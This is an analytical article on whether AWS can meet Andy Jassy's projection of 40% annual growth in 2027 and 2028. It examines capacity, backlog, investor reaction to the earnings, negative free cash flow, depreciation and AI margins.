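To grow 40% in 2027, AWS would have to grow about 8.5% a quarter, and to grow 40% again in 2028, about 8.9% a quarter. It grew 8.9% in the third quarter of 2026, or 7.7% after adjusting for the number of days. If it kept growing 7.7% a quarter, revenue would rise about 36% in 2027. For Jassy's projection to hold, AWS must therefore maintain its recent pace or improve on it slightly, even as revenue gets larger.

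Post's capacity estimates suggest AWS could keep growing 8.5% a quarter through 2027. Its annualized revenue would reach $277 billion by the end of that year. Spread over 31 gigawatts, that is $8.9 billion per gigawatt, close to the $8.8 billion he estimates AWS was earning in the third quarter of 2025. AWS would have to finish its sites on time and fill them, but it wouldn't need to raise prices.

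For 2028, AWS would need to add about 13 gigawatts in a single year at the same revenue per gigawatt, more than three times what it added in 2025. Newer chips may bring in more revenue from the same power, which would reduce the capacity needed. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, so it can raise revenue per gigawatt much more in 2028 than in 2027.

### Amazon's grounds for the projection

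Companies as large as Amazon rarely forecast a single business's growth two years ahead. Jeffrey Favuzza of the investment bank Jefferies called a multi-year outlook practically unheard of for a cloud giant, according to MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026).

Jassy's best argument is that much of the work is already planned. Amazon has mapped out its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters, through late 2028 or early 2029. Millward reported that Jassy also told investors he could see deals for hundreds of megawatts, or whole gigawatts, into 2029, and that AWS was saving "a fair bit of capacity". A summary of the July call in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) reports that customers were reserving most of the capacity for 2027 and 2028.

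Signed contracts probably cover less than half of the roughly $591 billion in revenue projected for AWS over 2027 and 2028. If customers used up the $578 billion backlog evenly over 4.1 years, the average remaining term at the end of 2025, it would supply about $282 billion in those two years, or 48% of the projection. The share is probably lower, because the contracts signed since then include Anthropic's ten-year agreement. The rest of the revenue would have to come from purchases that customers haven't yet committed to. This isn't alarming, because AWS has always earned a large part of its revenue outside long contracts.

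The projection can also be checked against the chips AWS plans to install. If AWS rented out all two million of the Nvidia GPUs that Garman announced, around the clock at $3 an hour each, they would bring in about $53 billion a year. The projection requires AWS to add $169 billion between 2026 and 2028, so Trainium and core services would have to supply more than two-thirds of the increase.

Jassy expects ordinary companies to provide much of the later growth, since they are still very early in using inference at scale. He thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, AWS's original server rental business. He reasons that six to eight models will each be able to handle at least 95% of work within two or three years, and that most customers will switch between several of them, which gives those customers a reason to buy them all in one place.

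If 5,000 companies each spent an extra $5 million a year on AI at AWS, revenue would rise by $25 billion, more than a third of the increase needed in 2027. But an early market can stay small for longer than its suppliers expect. According to 刘蕊's summary of the October call, Jassy also argued that cheaper inference would increase demand. That would raise revenue only if usage grew faster than prices fell.

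Goldman Sachs's forecasts are compatible with Jassy's figure for 2027. The bank expects Amazon's total revenue to rise from about $825 billion in 2026 to $962 billion in 2027, according to 许超 (2026), in *华尔街看到了AWS的野心，却看不清亚马逊广告业务的未来*. If AWS grew 40%, the rest of Amazon's revenue would have to grow about 10% to match that forecast, which is roughly its third-quarter growth rate adjusted for the move of Prime Day.

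Favuzza thought growth could exceed 40% if AWS's figures began to include Trainium sales to outside buyers, though Amazon may report those sales in another segment.

### Why the shares fell about 7%

Investors sold the shares despite this projection, partly because AWS's growth, though above the published consensus, was lower than many large investors had hoped. Brent Thill of Jefferies put those investors' benchmark at over 40%, MarketWatch reported, and Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs put it at 42% or more.

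AWS's revenue was about $0.2 billion short of the level needed for 40% growth and $0.9 billion short of that for 42%. At around $250 a share, a 7% fall in Amazon's share price took roughly $190 billion off its market value. A shortfall of less than $1 billion could explain much of that loss only if it changed investors' expectations for future years.

Several other disappointments had nothing to do with AWS:

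- Advertising revenue grew 12%, after 26% in the previous quarter, when analysts had expected 18%.
- Total revenue was $201.9 billion, against the $202.2 billion analysts had forecast.
- Earnings were $1.89 a share, against a forecast of $1.97.
- Amazon's guidance for operating income in the holiday quarter, $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion, was lower than analysts had predicted.

Advertising probably worried investors most, because it is very profitable. Amazon blamed the change in Prime Day's date for about 8.5 points of the slowdown. Without the change, advertising would have grown about 20%. But analysts had known about the new date for months, so they had presumably allowed for at least some of the effect. Some also fear that shoppers will use AI agents to buy for them, and agents don't look at advertisements. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its site. Jassy said few customers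 were shopping that way yet.

Amazon also reported at a bad time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reported disappointing results the evening before, and its shares plunged on the day Amazon reported, according to D'Innocenzio. Investors were already nervous about how much cash the big cloud companies were spending, and Jassy then told them Amazon would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

The 7% fall can't be divided among these causes. It also isn't evidence that AWS's growth was weak or about to end, since a share price depends on what investors had expected. Analysts remained positive in late November, when 59 rated the shares a buy and none a sell (Jadeja, 2026, *Amazon Has 59 Buy Ratings and Not a Single Sell*).

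### Negative cash flow and how fast the spending pays back

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025 to negative $42.4 billion a year later. Its operations generated $37.6 billion more cash, but it spent $94.8 billion more on property and equipment. Fortune reported that free cash flow was negative $7.6 billion in the year to June 2026, so most of the decline was recent.

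Jassy replies that the equipment pays for itself quickly and that the payback period is getting shorter. In July he said servers and networking equipment broke even in less than three years, while AI capacity contracts ran for at least five. A business can buy equipment on those terms and still lose cash for years if it keeps buying more. In a simple example, a company buys servers that each return a third of their price every year, starting the year after purchase. It raises its spending by half each year, then holds it level from the third year.

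| Year | Spent on new servers ($ billion) | Cash from earlier servers ($ billion) | Net cash ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | -10.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 3.3 | -11.7 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 8.3 | -14.2 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 15.8 | -6.7 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 23.3 | +0.8 |

Every server in the example is a good investment, yet the company loses more cash each year until its spending levels off. Amazon's spending is still rising, so its negative cash flow fits Jassy's account, but it would also fit a company that was overbuilding. If Amazon were overbuilding, customers would no longer pay good prices for its servers in their fourth and fifth years.

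AWS was charging a premium for short-term use of older Trainium chips in 2026, which supports Jassy's argument, but it was doing so during a shortage. Post warned that the industry might eventually overbuild, which would put pressure on cloud prices. Jassy told investors that AWS's long-term returns didn't depend on scarce supply, but that can't be tested until the shortage ends.

Depreciation will rise whatever happens to prices. If three-quarters of Amazon's $220 billion of spending in 2026 goes to AWS, and two-thirds of that buys servers and networking equipment that last five years, those machines would add $22 billion a year to AWS's costs. The buildings would add perhaps another $2 billion. Together that is about a third of the $70 billion of revenue AWS would add in 2027. In early 2026, depreciation was only 19% of revenue, so AWS's margin would tend to fall unless other costs grew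 more slowly than revenue. SemiAnalysis noted that AWS writes off servers over five years, the shortest period among the large cloud companies, so it recognizes these costs sooner than the others do.

Memory prices add to the strain because they raise the cost of every new server. In July, Amazon said new contracts would reflect the higher cost of components, according to Statementdog's summary. That does little to recover the added cost of supplying capacity AWS has already sold at an agreed price.

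AI's lower margins matter more as AI becomes a larger part of the business. If AI earned a 25% margin and core services about 42%, AWS's current mix of the two would produce roughly the 38.7% margin it reported. If AI made up half of revenue, the margin would fall to about 33%. On $345 billion of revenue, AWS would still make around $115 billion of operating income, far more than it does now. Lower margins wouldn't prevent 40% growth, but they would leave Amazon with less cash to pay for it.

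Jassy has said Amazon won't spend the money if the demand isn't there. This is partly credible, because AWS installs chips last and could leave a finished building empty to save the cost of filling it. But it couldn't recover what it had already spent on land, power connections and buildings, and growth would slow soon after the installations did.
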